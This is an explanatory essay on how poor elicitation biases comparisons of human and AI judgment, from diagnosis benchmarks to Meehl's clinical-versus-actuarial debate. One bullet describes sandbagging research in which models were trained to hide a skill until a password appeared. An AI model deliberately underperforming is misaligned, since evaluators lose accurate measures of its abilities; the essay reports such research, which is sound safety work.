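# Comparing human and AI judgment when one side was poorly elicited

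## What does it mean to elicit a judgment, and how can it go wrong?

Many studies compare human judgment with a statistical formula or an AI system. The researchers give both sides the same kind of cases, score the answers and report which side did better. The scores depend on each side's ability, but they also depend, sometimes heavily, on how the researchers ran the test.

Medical diagnosis offers a simple example. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, asked doctors to list the possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first from memory and then with search engines and medical references. The right diagnosis appeared on about 36% of the lists before the search and 44.5% after it. Some of that gain may come from the second look at the case, which took about seven minutes,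 rather than from the references. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o3 under different conditions on hard cases from the same journal. With a short prompt that explained little more than how to ask a question or order a test, o3 reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases. The score rose to 85.5% when they had o3 play a panel of five doctors who debate each step, ran several such panels on each case, and had one more panel choose the final answer. Neither the doctors nor the model had further training between attempts.

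### Terms

Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a judgment or a performance from a person or a model: giving instructions, information, time, tools, practice beforehand and incentives, and combining several answers into one. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a judge (a person, a formula or a model) could reach under stated conditions and the score it got in the test. A judge is under-elicited when this gap is large.

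The phrase "under stated conditions" matters because the size of the gap depends on the conditions chosen for comparison. The doctors answering from memory had a gap of roughly 8 percentage points compared with work with references. The gap might be much larger compared with a week's work with a team of specialists, but McDuff and colleagues did not test this.

Not every failure comes from poor elicitation. If a software bug cuts off the end of a model's instructions and the model then misses the task, fixing the bug will reveal an ability the model already had. If the model still reasons wrongly about a point of chemistry after testers have given it every reasonable aid, the failure looks like a limit of the model. Many failures fall in between, and testers disagree about them. Psychologists make a related distinction between performance, which an experimenter observes, and competence, which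 the experimenter infers. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) credit the use of this distinction in the field to a 2020 paper by Firestone, who warned that people and machines often take the "same" test in different ways.

A head-to-head comparison is a study that scores people and a formula or AI system on the same kind of cases. The human baseline is the human score that readers compare the AI system's score with. An AI score of 80% is impressive if experts score 40% but poor if they score 95%. Some tests have no human baseline. Ying and colleagues collected human baselines for nine benchmarks of social and moral reasoning, and their participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average. Readers who had assumed that people would score close to 100% would have misjudged an AI system's score on those benchmarks.

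A scaffold, which many writers call a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, prompts, memory or several attempts. Its effect can be larger than the difference between two generations of model. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test run by the organisation ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's harness the same model scored 99.9%, as Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). That headline gives the harness too much credit, because each score reflects the model and harness together. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison of five models under three scaffolds, says that published scores in general mix what the model can do with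 what the scaffold lets it do.

### How a test can hold people back

Most of the causes on the human side are ordinary features of a study that has to finish on time and within its budget.

- Missing information: a doctor interviews an actor who plays the patient, with no medical chart to review.
- No tools: Nori and colleagues told their doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source.
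- Little time: a recruiter who normally spends an evening on a shortlist gets two minutes per application.
- No practice or feedback: the doctors in the same diagnosis study completed 36 cases each on average and never learned whether an answer was right.
- Weak incentives: Ying and colleagues paid their online participants a flat 15 dollars an hour, so a careful answer earned no more than a careless one.
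- An unfamiliar interface: a doctor who usually talks to patients in a consulting room types questions and test orders into a chat window built for the study.
- Working alone: in a 2026 study of its diagnostic system, Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians and not with specialist teams, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).
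- The wrong question: a family doctor, whose normal job is to form a first suspicion of cancer and refer the patient, has to name the exact final diagnosis.

A restriction may have a good reason. The cases that Nori and colleagues used are on the internet, so a doctor with a search engine might have found the published answer instead of working it out. Their ban on search engines prevented this but made the test less like medical practice. The flat hourly rate that Ying and colleagues paid is also easy to defend, because they wanted to know how people's opinions vary, not how well people can do when they try hard.

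Some items on the list may not lower the score. McDuff and colleagues expected doctors to be slow with an AI interface they had never seen, but the doctors took 7.29 minutes per case with it, against 7.19 minutes with the search tools they already knew. This result concerns time, not accuracy, but it is a reason not to dismiss a human score as worthless just by counting handicaps.

### How a test can hold models back

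Models have a matching set of causes. Some of them come down to a setting that the tester never touched.

- An old or small model: a research team tests GPT-4o mini when the larger GPT-4o is already available.
- A poor prompt: the instructions ask for "the answer" and never mention that a ranked list would earn credit.
- Reasoning switched off: the tester uses a model that can work through a problem at length before it answers, but leaves that setting off to save money.
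- No tools: a model multiplies long numbers without access to a calculator or a programming language.
- A small budget: the test software stops the model after a fixed amount of text, halfway through a long programming task.
- One attempt: in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a comparison with physicians, an investigator put each case to each model once, through its public web page.
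- Refusal: a model declines to give medical advice and the tester records a wrong answer. The researchers behind *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* guarded against this by resubmitting a declined question up to two more times.
- Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability: for *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide a skill until the prompt contained a password, and then tested which techniques could bring the skill out.

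The last item is uncommon among paid volunteers, though a professional who expects to lose her job because of a test might have a motive for it. The password-locked models are artificial, but they let researchers study a hidden ability they already know is there, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model.

Together, these choices can have a considerable effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and scaffolds to bring those abilities out. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research estimating that such techniques help about as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

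*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) looked at how often academic papers fall into the first few traps. It searched for papers published between 2022 and early 2026 that evaluate language models, and placed the tested models on a general index of capability. The median paper's best model trailed the strongest public model of the time by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure relies on estimated test dates, since most papers don't give one. Among the 746 papers that state the date and whose model has a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, so readers often can't tell whether the model was under-elicited.

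Gringras and Salahshoor also use a hypothetical example to show how small losses could compound. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance and the losses are independent, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its performance. At 95% each, it keeps 63%. Real settings do interact, though. For example, extra thinking time can make up for a missing tool. The same arithmetic applies to a doctor who works alone, without references, in an unfamiliar interface, and those handicaps may also overlap.

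The gap is harder to measure for humans than for models. A researcher can run the same model on the same cases under fifty different settings, and each run starts fresh. But a doctor remembers a case they have already seen, so McDuff and colleagues could compare memory with search in only one order.

### Three research traditions

The question of who judges better has come up in three fields that developed largely apart, and each has its own habits of elicitation.

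The oldest is the dispute over clinical and actuarial prediction, which the psychologist Paul Meehl set out in a 1954 book. In clinical prediction, an expert combines the information in their head, as when a parole officer reads a prisoner's file and forms an impression. Actuarial prediction, also called mechanical or statistical prediction, applies a fixed rule or formula derived from data, such as a table that adds points for age and previous convictions. Meehl found that formulas generally did as well as the experts or better, and critics have argued ever since about whether the experts had a fair chance.

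Forecasting tournaments ask many people to put probabilities on questions that will have a definite answer by a set date, such as whether a government will fall before June. The best-known series, which a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, made superforecasters famous. These are people selected for a record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts. Researchers in this field experimented with elicitation by training some forecasters and not others, putting some into teams, and trying different ways of averaging the answers.

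Tournaments usually keep score with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives one event a probability of 80% and another a probability of 30%. The first event happens and the second does not:

- first forecast: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- second forecast: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
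- Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.065 is good, although two forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. (Some publications use an older version of the formula that gives exactly double these values for yes-or-no questions.)

The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives the best expected score, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Suppose instead that the tester accepts only "yes" or "no" and treats the replies as forecasts of 100% and 0%. The same forecaster says yes, and the expected score worsens to 0.3, because three times in ten the answer is wrong and scores 1. The forecaster's knowledge has not changed, so the elicitation gap of 0.09 comes entirely from the form of the question.

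Capability evaluations are the newest of the three traditions. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups use them to find out what a model can do, often to assess whether it is dangerous. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation practically, as a procedure that produces an upper limit on how high the models in question should score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. If a model was under-elicited, for example because a better prompt would have raised its score, that limit is too low. Evaluators in this tradition therefore worry a great deal about models that do worse in the test than they could, but they have paid less attention to whether the people in the human baseline did their best.

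### Why the comparisons matter

People use comparisons of human and AI judgment to argue that AI can, or cannot, take over work that people now do or check. If a comparison under-elicits the doctors' judgment, a hospital may drop a human check worth keeping. If it under-elicits the model's, the hospital may keep staff on a task that software does better, or a regulator may underestimate the harm people could do with the model.

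In 2026, newspaper readers could find support for either view. In the Microsoft study that EconoTimes covered in October, the AI system diagnosed 83% of complex cases and physicians with references diagnosed 36%. In April, Fierce Healthcare covered a study of 21 general-purpose models under the headline *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Every model in that study reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models were weak at listing the possible diagnoses along the way. Most readers would take the headline to mean that the models often get the final diagnosis wrong.

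Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit state a conclusion about "AI" as a category rather than about the particular models tested. A doctor or legislator can then read that AI fails at diagnosis when the study tested only one small model with its reasoning turned off. But they did not rerun any of the tests with stronger models or better settings, so nobody knows how many of the negative findings would change.

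## How does an elicitation gap bias the result?

An elicitation gap on either side shifts the measured difference between people and AI, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Let A be the score the AI system could reach under the stated conditions and H the score the people could reach. Let a and h be their elicitation gaps. The AI system then scores A − a in the test and the people score H − h, so the AI system's observed lead is:

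(A − a) − (H − h) = (A − H) + h − a

The true lead is A − H and the bias is h − a. A gap on the human side flatters the AI system, and a gap on the AI side flatters the people. Equal gaps cancel out, so a poorly run study can still get the difference right even though both scores are too low. (With Brier scores, where lower is better, the signs reverse.)

Testers rarely know a or h. They may still be able to argue that each gap lies between zero and some limit, u_h for the people and u_a for the AI system. The true lead equals the observed lead minus h plus a. It is smallest if the people have the largest possible gap and the AI system has none, and largest in the opposite case:

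observed lead − u_h ≤ A − H ≤ observed lead + u_a

If the AI system scores 80 and the people score 60, the AI system's observed lead is 20 points. If better conditions could have added at most 16 points to the human score, the true lead is at least 4, and the AI system is ahead however large its own gap is. If they could have added up to 25, the true lead could be as low as −5, and nobody can tell from the study which side is better. If better elicitation could also have added up to 10 points to the AI system's score, the true lead could be as large as 30.

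Upper limits on the gaps are hard to find. A measured gain, such as the 8 points that the doctors in the study by McDuff and colleagues added after a search, gives only a rough minimum for the gap. An upper limit requires an argument about everything else that might have helped. The scale always provides one, because nobody can score above 100. In the example, the people could gain up to 40 more points and the AI system up to 20, so the AI system's true lead lies between −20 and 40, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

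Some human shortfalls come from disagreement with the answer key rather than from poor elicitation. On one of the benchmarks that Ying and colleagues checked, the task is to judge whether a remark is supportive. People agreed with the answer key 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Participants rated it 69.4 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive, but the key labels it unsupportive. Paying people more would not make them agree with a key that most of them think is wrong.

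The score H also needs a named population. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that "human level" often means the level of whichever people were easy to recruit. They propose to grade test questions by the share p of the world's population that would answer correctly, and to set the difficulty level at −log(p) in a suitable base. In base 10, a question that 5% of people can answer has level 1.3. No one has tested a random sample of humanity, so they had language models extrapolate from school tests and similar data. A hospital that wants to know whether software reads scans as well as its radiologists needs a sample of radiologists. If the study tested students, their lower score would reflect what they never learned, and better test conditions would not remove the difference.

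### Why more participants do not help

Recruiting more people reduces random error but not bias. Suppose doctors would average 65 with references and 60 without them, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a study of 25 doctors without references finds a mean of 60, the 95% confidence interval is about 54 to 66, which includes 65. With 2,500 doctors and the same mean, the interval narrows to about 59.4 to 60.6. The larger study measures performance without references more precisely, but a reader who takes it as a measurement of what doctors can do will still underestimate them by 5 points, and with more confidence.

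Random error widens the limits above. If the observed lead of 20 points has a margin of error of 6 points either way, the lower limit with u_h = 16 falls from 4 to −2, so the AI system may not be ahead.

### Which results stand

When only one side was under-elicited, the direction of the bias is known, and some results survive it.

| | Only the people were under-elicited | Only the AI system was under-elicited |
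|---|---|---|
| The AI system scored higher | May not stand: the people might have won under better conditions | Stands: the true lead is at least as large as the observed one |
| The people scored higher | Stands: the true lead is at least as large as the observed one | May not stand: the AI system might have won under better conditions |

Suppose a research team tests an old model with a one-line prompt, and it beats specialists who had references and an afternoon per case. A better prompt could only have widened the lead, so the complaint that the team tested the model badly is correct but does not weaken the result. If the specialists had instead worked from memory with two minutes per case, the model's win would stand only if their elicitation gap was smaller than its lead. A reader checking a comparison should first look at how the testers treated the side that lost. If both sides were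 under-elicited, which is common, the reader can't settle the comparison from the table and has to go back to the limits.

### When success misleads

The table relies on the rule of thumb that success proves an ability but failure does not prove its absence, because a failure can have many other explanations. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may get a vase wrong because the room is dark or he is distracted, but he still has the skill.

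Kevin could also succeed for other reasons. He may have seen these vases before, with their labels, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which in this collection happen to be the forgeries.

Leaked answers are the most familiar version of this problem in AI. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset for testing whether a system can tell cause from effect. Its correct answers were therefore poor evidence that it could reason about causes. A doctor's correct answer is also poor evidence of skill if the doctor read the test case in a journal last year. Leaks also break the formula's assumption that gaps are never negative, because the AI system scores higher than it would on fresh cases. If leaked answers could account for up to 10 of its 80 points, the lower end of the true lead with u_h = 16 drops from 4 to −6.

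Testers often try many settings and report the best one, so luck can inflate the score. A system that guesses at random has about one chance in a thousand of answering all ten yes-or-no questions on a test correctly. But if a tester tries 1,000 random guessers, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%. Trying a thousand prompts on a small test can similarly produce a high score by luck. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of cases and reporting its score on another.

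A shortcut can also work on the test but fail elsewhere. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests where it had to judge whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Harding and Sharadin recount that McCoy and colleagues traced much of this success to crude rules, such as answering yes whenever the conclusion shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on new examples that McCoy and colleagues designed to make those rules give the wrong answer.

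Some of the ability a model shows with a scaffold may belong to the scaffold's designer. A doctor could write software that makes a model ask about fever, then travel, then rashes, and then choose from a list of twelve diseases that the doctor drew up. A correct diagnosis would then be partly the doctor's work. This is no problem for a clinic that wants to buy the whole package, but the score is weak evidence of how well the package would diagnose patients whose disease is not on the list. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating very elaborate scaffolding as a change to the model itself, so that the score applies to a new system and not to the original model.

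### One answer against many

Testers can also create a gap by how they combine answers, even if everyone's working conditions stay the same. Suppose eight teams of programmers work on a set of problems, and each team has a 20% chance of solving any given one. The teams' mean score is 20%. But the testers could instead count a problem as solved if any team solved it. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the human score becomes about 83%.

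A model that also has a 20% chance of solving each problem, and gets one attempt, ties with the average team but trails the pooled teams by 63 percentage points. This gap comes entirely from how attempts are counted, since the model would also reach 83% with eight independent attempts.

In practice, attempts are not independent. If all eight teams solve the same easy fifth of the problems, pooling adds nothing and the human score stays at 20%. One model's attempts may overlap more than those of eight different teams, because the model is likely to repeat its own mistakes. Giving both sides the same number of attempts therefore doesn't guarantee that they benefit equally. Counting a success by any team also makes sense only where someone can recognise the right answer. Programmers can run software to see whether it works, but a patient given eight different diagnoses can't tell which one is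 right.

Comparing a model's single answer with the median of a crowd causes a similar problem. Five people estimate how many cases of an illness a city will record next month. Their estimates are 60, 80, 105, 130 and 150, and the city records 100. They miss by 29 on average, but their median, 105, misses by only 5. A model that answers once, with 85, misses by 15, so it does better than the average person but worse than the crowd's median. The median is the right comparison if the city has a panel of forecasters, but if one analyst makes the estimate, the average error is closer to what the model would replace.

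### How the time limit can reverse the result

A and H also depend on how long each side may work. In this invented example the model does most of its useful work early, while the people need time to understand the task:

| Time per task | People's score | Model's score | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| 32 hours | 70 | 46 | −24 |

Each row can be accurate, but someone who uses the two-hour result to argue about month-long projects ignores a gap of at least 50 points on the human side. A tester could also reasonably give both sides equal money instead of equal hours. Because a model may produce in ten minutes what takes a person a day, that budget may let the model make hundreds of attempts for the price of one person's afternoon.

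### How can anyone know what each side could do?

The formula assumes A and H are known, but a study measures only scores. Psychologists and philosophers have offered several accounts of how to infer ability from scores.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes its method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists staged puppet shows in which an object floated without support, the babies stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface, as though it surprised them. They understood something about falling but lacked the motor control to show it. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees merely lack the vocal tract for English raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned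 some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone wants the same care in comparisons with machines. Testers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or fit the task to each side. In one of his examples, an image-recognition program that must choose from a fixed list of labels makes what looks like a bizarre mistake, labeling a pattern of visual noise as a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

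*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, criticises that finding and re-analyses the data with a different statistical approach. The journal's reviewers noted that the paper's results still included classification significantly above chance. Agreement above chance can still be weak, so the experiment makes the program's errors look less strange but doesn't show that people and programs see the images alike.

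Firestone also describes a difference that remained under fair testing. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Both sides had the same labels, and sharper eyesight could not explain the human advantage. This result comes about as close as a failure can to showing that an ability is absent, though only for networks of that type.

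His question, however, is whether people and machines process information in similar ways. Imposing one side's limits on the other suits that question but can increase both elicitation gaps. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a program learns little from a test that imposes each one's limits on the other. His advice to fit the task to each side is more useful for that choice.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two biases against language models. One is to overlook side issues that stop a model from showing an ability it has. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people would solve it differently. The warning about side issues applies just as well to people. For unusual methods, the BERT case suggests checking whether the method still works on new examples. The word-matching rule deserved distrust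 because it failed on them. If it had kept working on every kind of case that users cared about, its strangeness would have been no reason to mark it down.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) argues that many critics of AI overestimate humans, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. In comparisons with apes, researchers have tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, then attributed the difference in results to species. Critics of AI often make the mistake by comparing it with an ideal human whom nobody has tested. For instance, they complain that a neural network needs thousands of pictures to learn what a child picks up from one encounter with a toy. Buckner replies that ten minutes with a toy may amount to tens of thousands of examples, because the child sees it from many angles and the brain replays the experience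 during sleep.

His count is open to dispute. At the rate he cites for human vision, ten to twelve images a second, ten minutes gives 6,000 to 7,200 views, many of them nearly identical. The rest of his count has to come from replays, which nobody can count precisely. He concedes that deciding what to include is hard. He argues convincingly that the encounter should not be counted as a single example, but he does not establish the right number.

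Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, warns of the opposite mistake and advises readers who hear that AI has beaten people to check how well the people did. He cites a study that compared ChatGPT's answers with answers physicians had posted on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. An answer on an internet forum is unlikely to be a doctor's best work. Buckner and Collins can both be right, because researchers can overestimate human performance when they only imagine it and still underestimate it when they measure it under poor conditions. Measuring people under good conditions would address both problems.

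Harding and Sharadin give the most exact definition of a capability. They say a model has one if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model counts as trying to add if addition is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require it to have intentions. Their test is that the answer should change when the question changes from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, but not when 23 + 34 is rephrased as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to reply "57" to everything fails this test, even though it gets 23 + 34 right.

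A model may score low because it did not try or because it lacks the ability. A model that refuses to answer is not trying, and Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves the ability in place. A model lacks the ability if it tries and fails under every reasonable condition. Harding and Sharadin also conclude that a fair comparison should use the prompt that works best for each model, because an identical prompt may hinder one model more than another. The same reasoning supports giving doctors and models different working conditions.

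The definition has difficulties, some of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. If training made a model incapable of ever trying to write hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still succeed if it tried. They point to a possible fix, which is to ask whether the model is likely to do anything that would lead to success. Leaving out non-attempts can also make a score look much better. If 100 patients each ask a medical question, and a model refuses 40 and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly, it is right in 90% of its attempts, but only 54% of the patients get a correct answer. Testers who leave out a model's refusals should also leave out the answers of human participants who clicked through without reading.

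The definition also doesn't account for the effort of finding the right conditions. A prompt that took a team of engineers six months to discover counts as much as one that a nurse could type in a minute. Anyone who uses the definition to compare people with models has to add a limit on the effort spent on each side.

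## Were clinicians given a fair chance against statistical formulas?

Critics of the research on clinical and actuarial prediction have argued since the 1950s that the studies, in effect, under-elicited the experts. In his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl asked the narrow question of whether an expert or a formula more accurately combines a fixed body of information about a person when there is a short list of possible outcomes. Recht (2025) stresses in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

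Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two methods. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did as well as the experts or better in every one. (Meehl had at first counted one study for the clinicians, but its statistics were faulty and it should have counted as a tie.)

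In the earliest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois and listed 21 facts about each, such as his age, offence and whether he had held a job. His formula counted the favourable facts. In the figures that Recht cites, one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Accounts of the prison psychiatrists' accuracy differ a little. Grove and Meehl say that the psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than the count did and failure much worse. By Recht's figures, 86% of the count's predictions of success and 51% of its predictions of failure were correct. The equivalent figures were 85% and 30% for one psychiatrist and 80% and 51% for another. The psychiatrists could also leave a man undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

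In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counselors and an equation each predicted the grades of new students. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counselors had these too, plus other tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but for men the equation explained 8% more of the variation in grades.

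Wittman's 1941 study found a much larger difference. Her scale added up 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Across the five outcome groups that Grove and Meehl tabulate, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced the later ratings of patients' outcomes, which would have raised the staff's score.

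### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Dawes, Faust and Meehl set out two conditions for a fair comparison in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). The expert and the formula should base their predictions on the same data, and researchers should test the formula on new cases.

The condition about data applies only to information about the case being judged. The two sides may have learned from different past cases, so a psychiatrist may draw on 20 years of practice and a formula on a file of 500 old records. Breaking the condition also does no harm if the side it favours still fails to win, as happened when Sarbin's counselors had extra information.

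The condition about fresh cases guards against formulas that fit chance patterns in the data. Suppose a researcher fits an equation that predicts the grades of 41 students from 10 irrelevant facts about each student, such as the last digit of their telephone number. With k irrelevant facts and n students, such an equation will on average appear to explain k/(n − 1) of the variation in grades. Here that is 10/40, or 25%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual grades (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A counselor whose predictions truly correlate 0.4 with grades would appear less accurate than the equation, even though the equation's correlation would fall to about zero on next year's students.

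The inflation shrinks as the number of cases grows. With 21 facts and 3,000 men, the same calculation gives an inflation of less than 1%. Burgess had no separate set of men to test his count on, but Grove and Meehl consider the problem negligible in his study because he did not fit weights to his facts.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health or human behaviour. The people making the predictions ranged from those with no experience of the task to medical specialists, and the formulas ranged from a single cut-off score to early artificial intelligence. The review excluded studies in which the two sides judged different people, or in which each side had information that the other lacked. It also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula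 could not, since the clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases.

The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons, so the team represented each study by its median difference. They counted a study as a clear win if that difference reached 0.1 on a common scale. Grove and Meehl explain that this corresponds to the difference between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. A smaller gap in hit rates is enough near the top of the scale, about 90% against 95%.

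Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, focused on predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research and extracted 92 effect sizes, 48 of which met their strictest criteria.

| | Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 (47%) | 52% |
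| About equal | 64 (47%) | 38% |
| Clinicians clearly better | 8 (6%) | 10% |

On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians in the analysis by Grove and colleagues and 13% more accurate in the strictest sample used by Ægisdóttir and colleagues. The two reviews draw partly on the same research, so their results are not independent.

These averages are modest, and "about equal" covers a wide range. A formula that is right 58% of the time counts as about equal to a clinician who is right 50% of the time, and so does one that is right 42% of the time. If better conditions had added about 8 percentage points to the clinicians' scores, as much as the doctors in the study by McDuff and colleagues gained after a search, many of the ties could become narrow wins for the clinicians. Where the formula clearly won, it would usually still be ahead, but sometimes by only a point or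 two.

Some formulas weren't given a fair chance either. Burgess gave a man's age the same weight as his criminal record, and Sarbin used two variables where he could have used ten. In the meta-analysis, formulas with fitted weights did best, ahead of simple sums, so some of the studies understate how well a formula could have done.

### When clinicians knew more than the formula

In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. The formula never had more information than the clinicians. Grove and Meehl therefore consider many of the comparisons biased in the clinicians' favor, and they suggest that this advantage, together with chance, explains the eight studies in which the clinicians were more accurate. Those eight studies had no obvious feature in common. The explanation is plausible, but eight studies are too few to rule out that clinicians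 really are better in some kinds of cases.

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview, contrary to what many clinicians would expect.

Meehl knew that an expert can notice things that no formula contains. In his best-known example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home, while the formula still gives 90%. Meehl answered that researchers can count how often experts are right when they make such exceptions.

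Suppose that over 100 Fridays the formula "he will go" is right 90 times, and that three of Glotz's ten absences have an unmistakable cause, such as the broken leg. An expert who departs from the formula only on those three Fridays is right 93 times. A second expert also departs from it on ten other Fridays because Glotz looks tired, which is a weak sign, and Glotz goes to the cinema on nine of them. That expert gains one correct prediction and loses nine, finishing with 85, five fewer than the formula.

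### The charge that clinicians were under-elicited

Robert Holt, a psychologist who worked on selecting trainee psychiatrists, made the best-known early argument that these comparisons were unfair to clinicians in *Clinical and Statistical Prediction* (1958). He pointed out that the maker of a formula studies the outcome, picks predictors related to it and tests the formula on new cases. In many of the studies, however, researchers asked clinicians to predict outcomes they had never studied, such as grades in a training course, from tests whose relation to those outcomes nobody had explained. Holt called this naive clinical prediction. He wanted researchers to test sophisticated clinical prediction instead, in which judges first learn what the outcome depends on and practise on earlier cases.

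In some of the studies in Meehl's review, clinicians were at an unfair disadvantage because they had to predict outcomes such as course grades without knowing what earned a good grade. But not all the studies had this flaw. Wittman's psychiatrists gave a prognosis at a diagnostic conference before treatment, which was part of their ordinary work.

Grove and Meehl also reply that experience and professional training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against formulas. This doesn't fully answer Holt, who asked for practice with known outcomes, because a clinician can work for decades without learning what became of most patients.

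Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a series of experiments by Lewis Goldberg and a colleague that provide a more direct answer to him. Goldberg had 29 judges decide whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, using profiles from a personality questionnaire. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A rule that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. The researchers then gave judges 300 new profiles to practise on, with the correct diagnosis printed on the back. Even after repeated sessions, none of the judges matched the rule's 70%. For this task at least, the lack of feedback doesn't explain why the judges did worse than the rule.

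The experiment still did not let the judges meet patients and ask them questions, as clinicians normally do. Giving both sides the same profile isolates how well they combine information but leaves out any skill in gathering it. Jack Sawyer took up this problem in *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966), sorting 45 studies by how the researchers had collected the data (through clinicians, through tests and records, or both) and by whether a person or a formula had combined them.

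Formulas combined the data at least as well as people did, however the researchers had collected it. Predictions were best when researchers collected data both ways and a formula combined it. Sawyer concluded that clinicians might contribute most by recording their judgments in a form that a formula can use. He included studies in which clinicians had held interviews, so his result answers the complaint that researchers had deprived them of interviews. The result also supports the clinicians, because their observations could improve the prediction, a point that summaries of the debate often omit.

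In *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004), Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger accepted that formulas often combine information better than people do. But they objected that critics of clinicians used the word "clinical" for both an informal way of combining facts and the professional who supplies them. Evidence against the informal method doesn't show how well clinicians observe their patients. With one of Westen and Weinberger's tools, a clinician sorts 200 statements by how well each fits a patient, and a formula scores the result. In their terms, the clinician is then the source of a statistical prediction.

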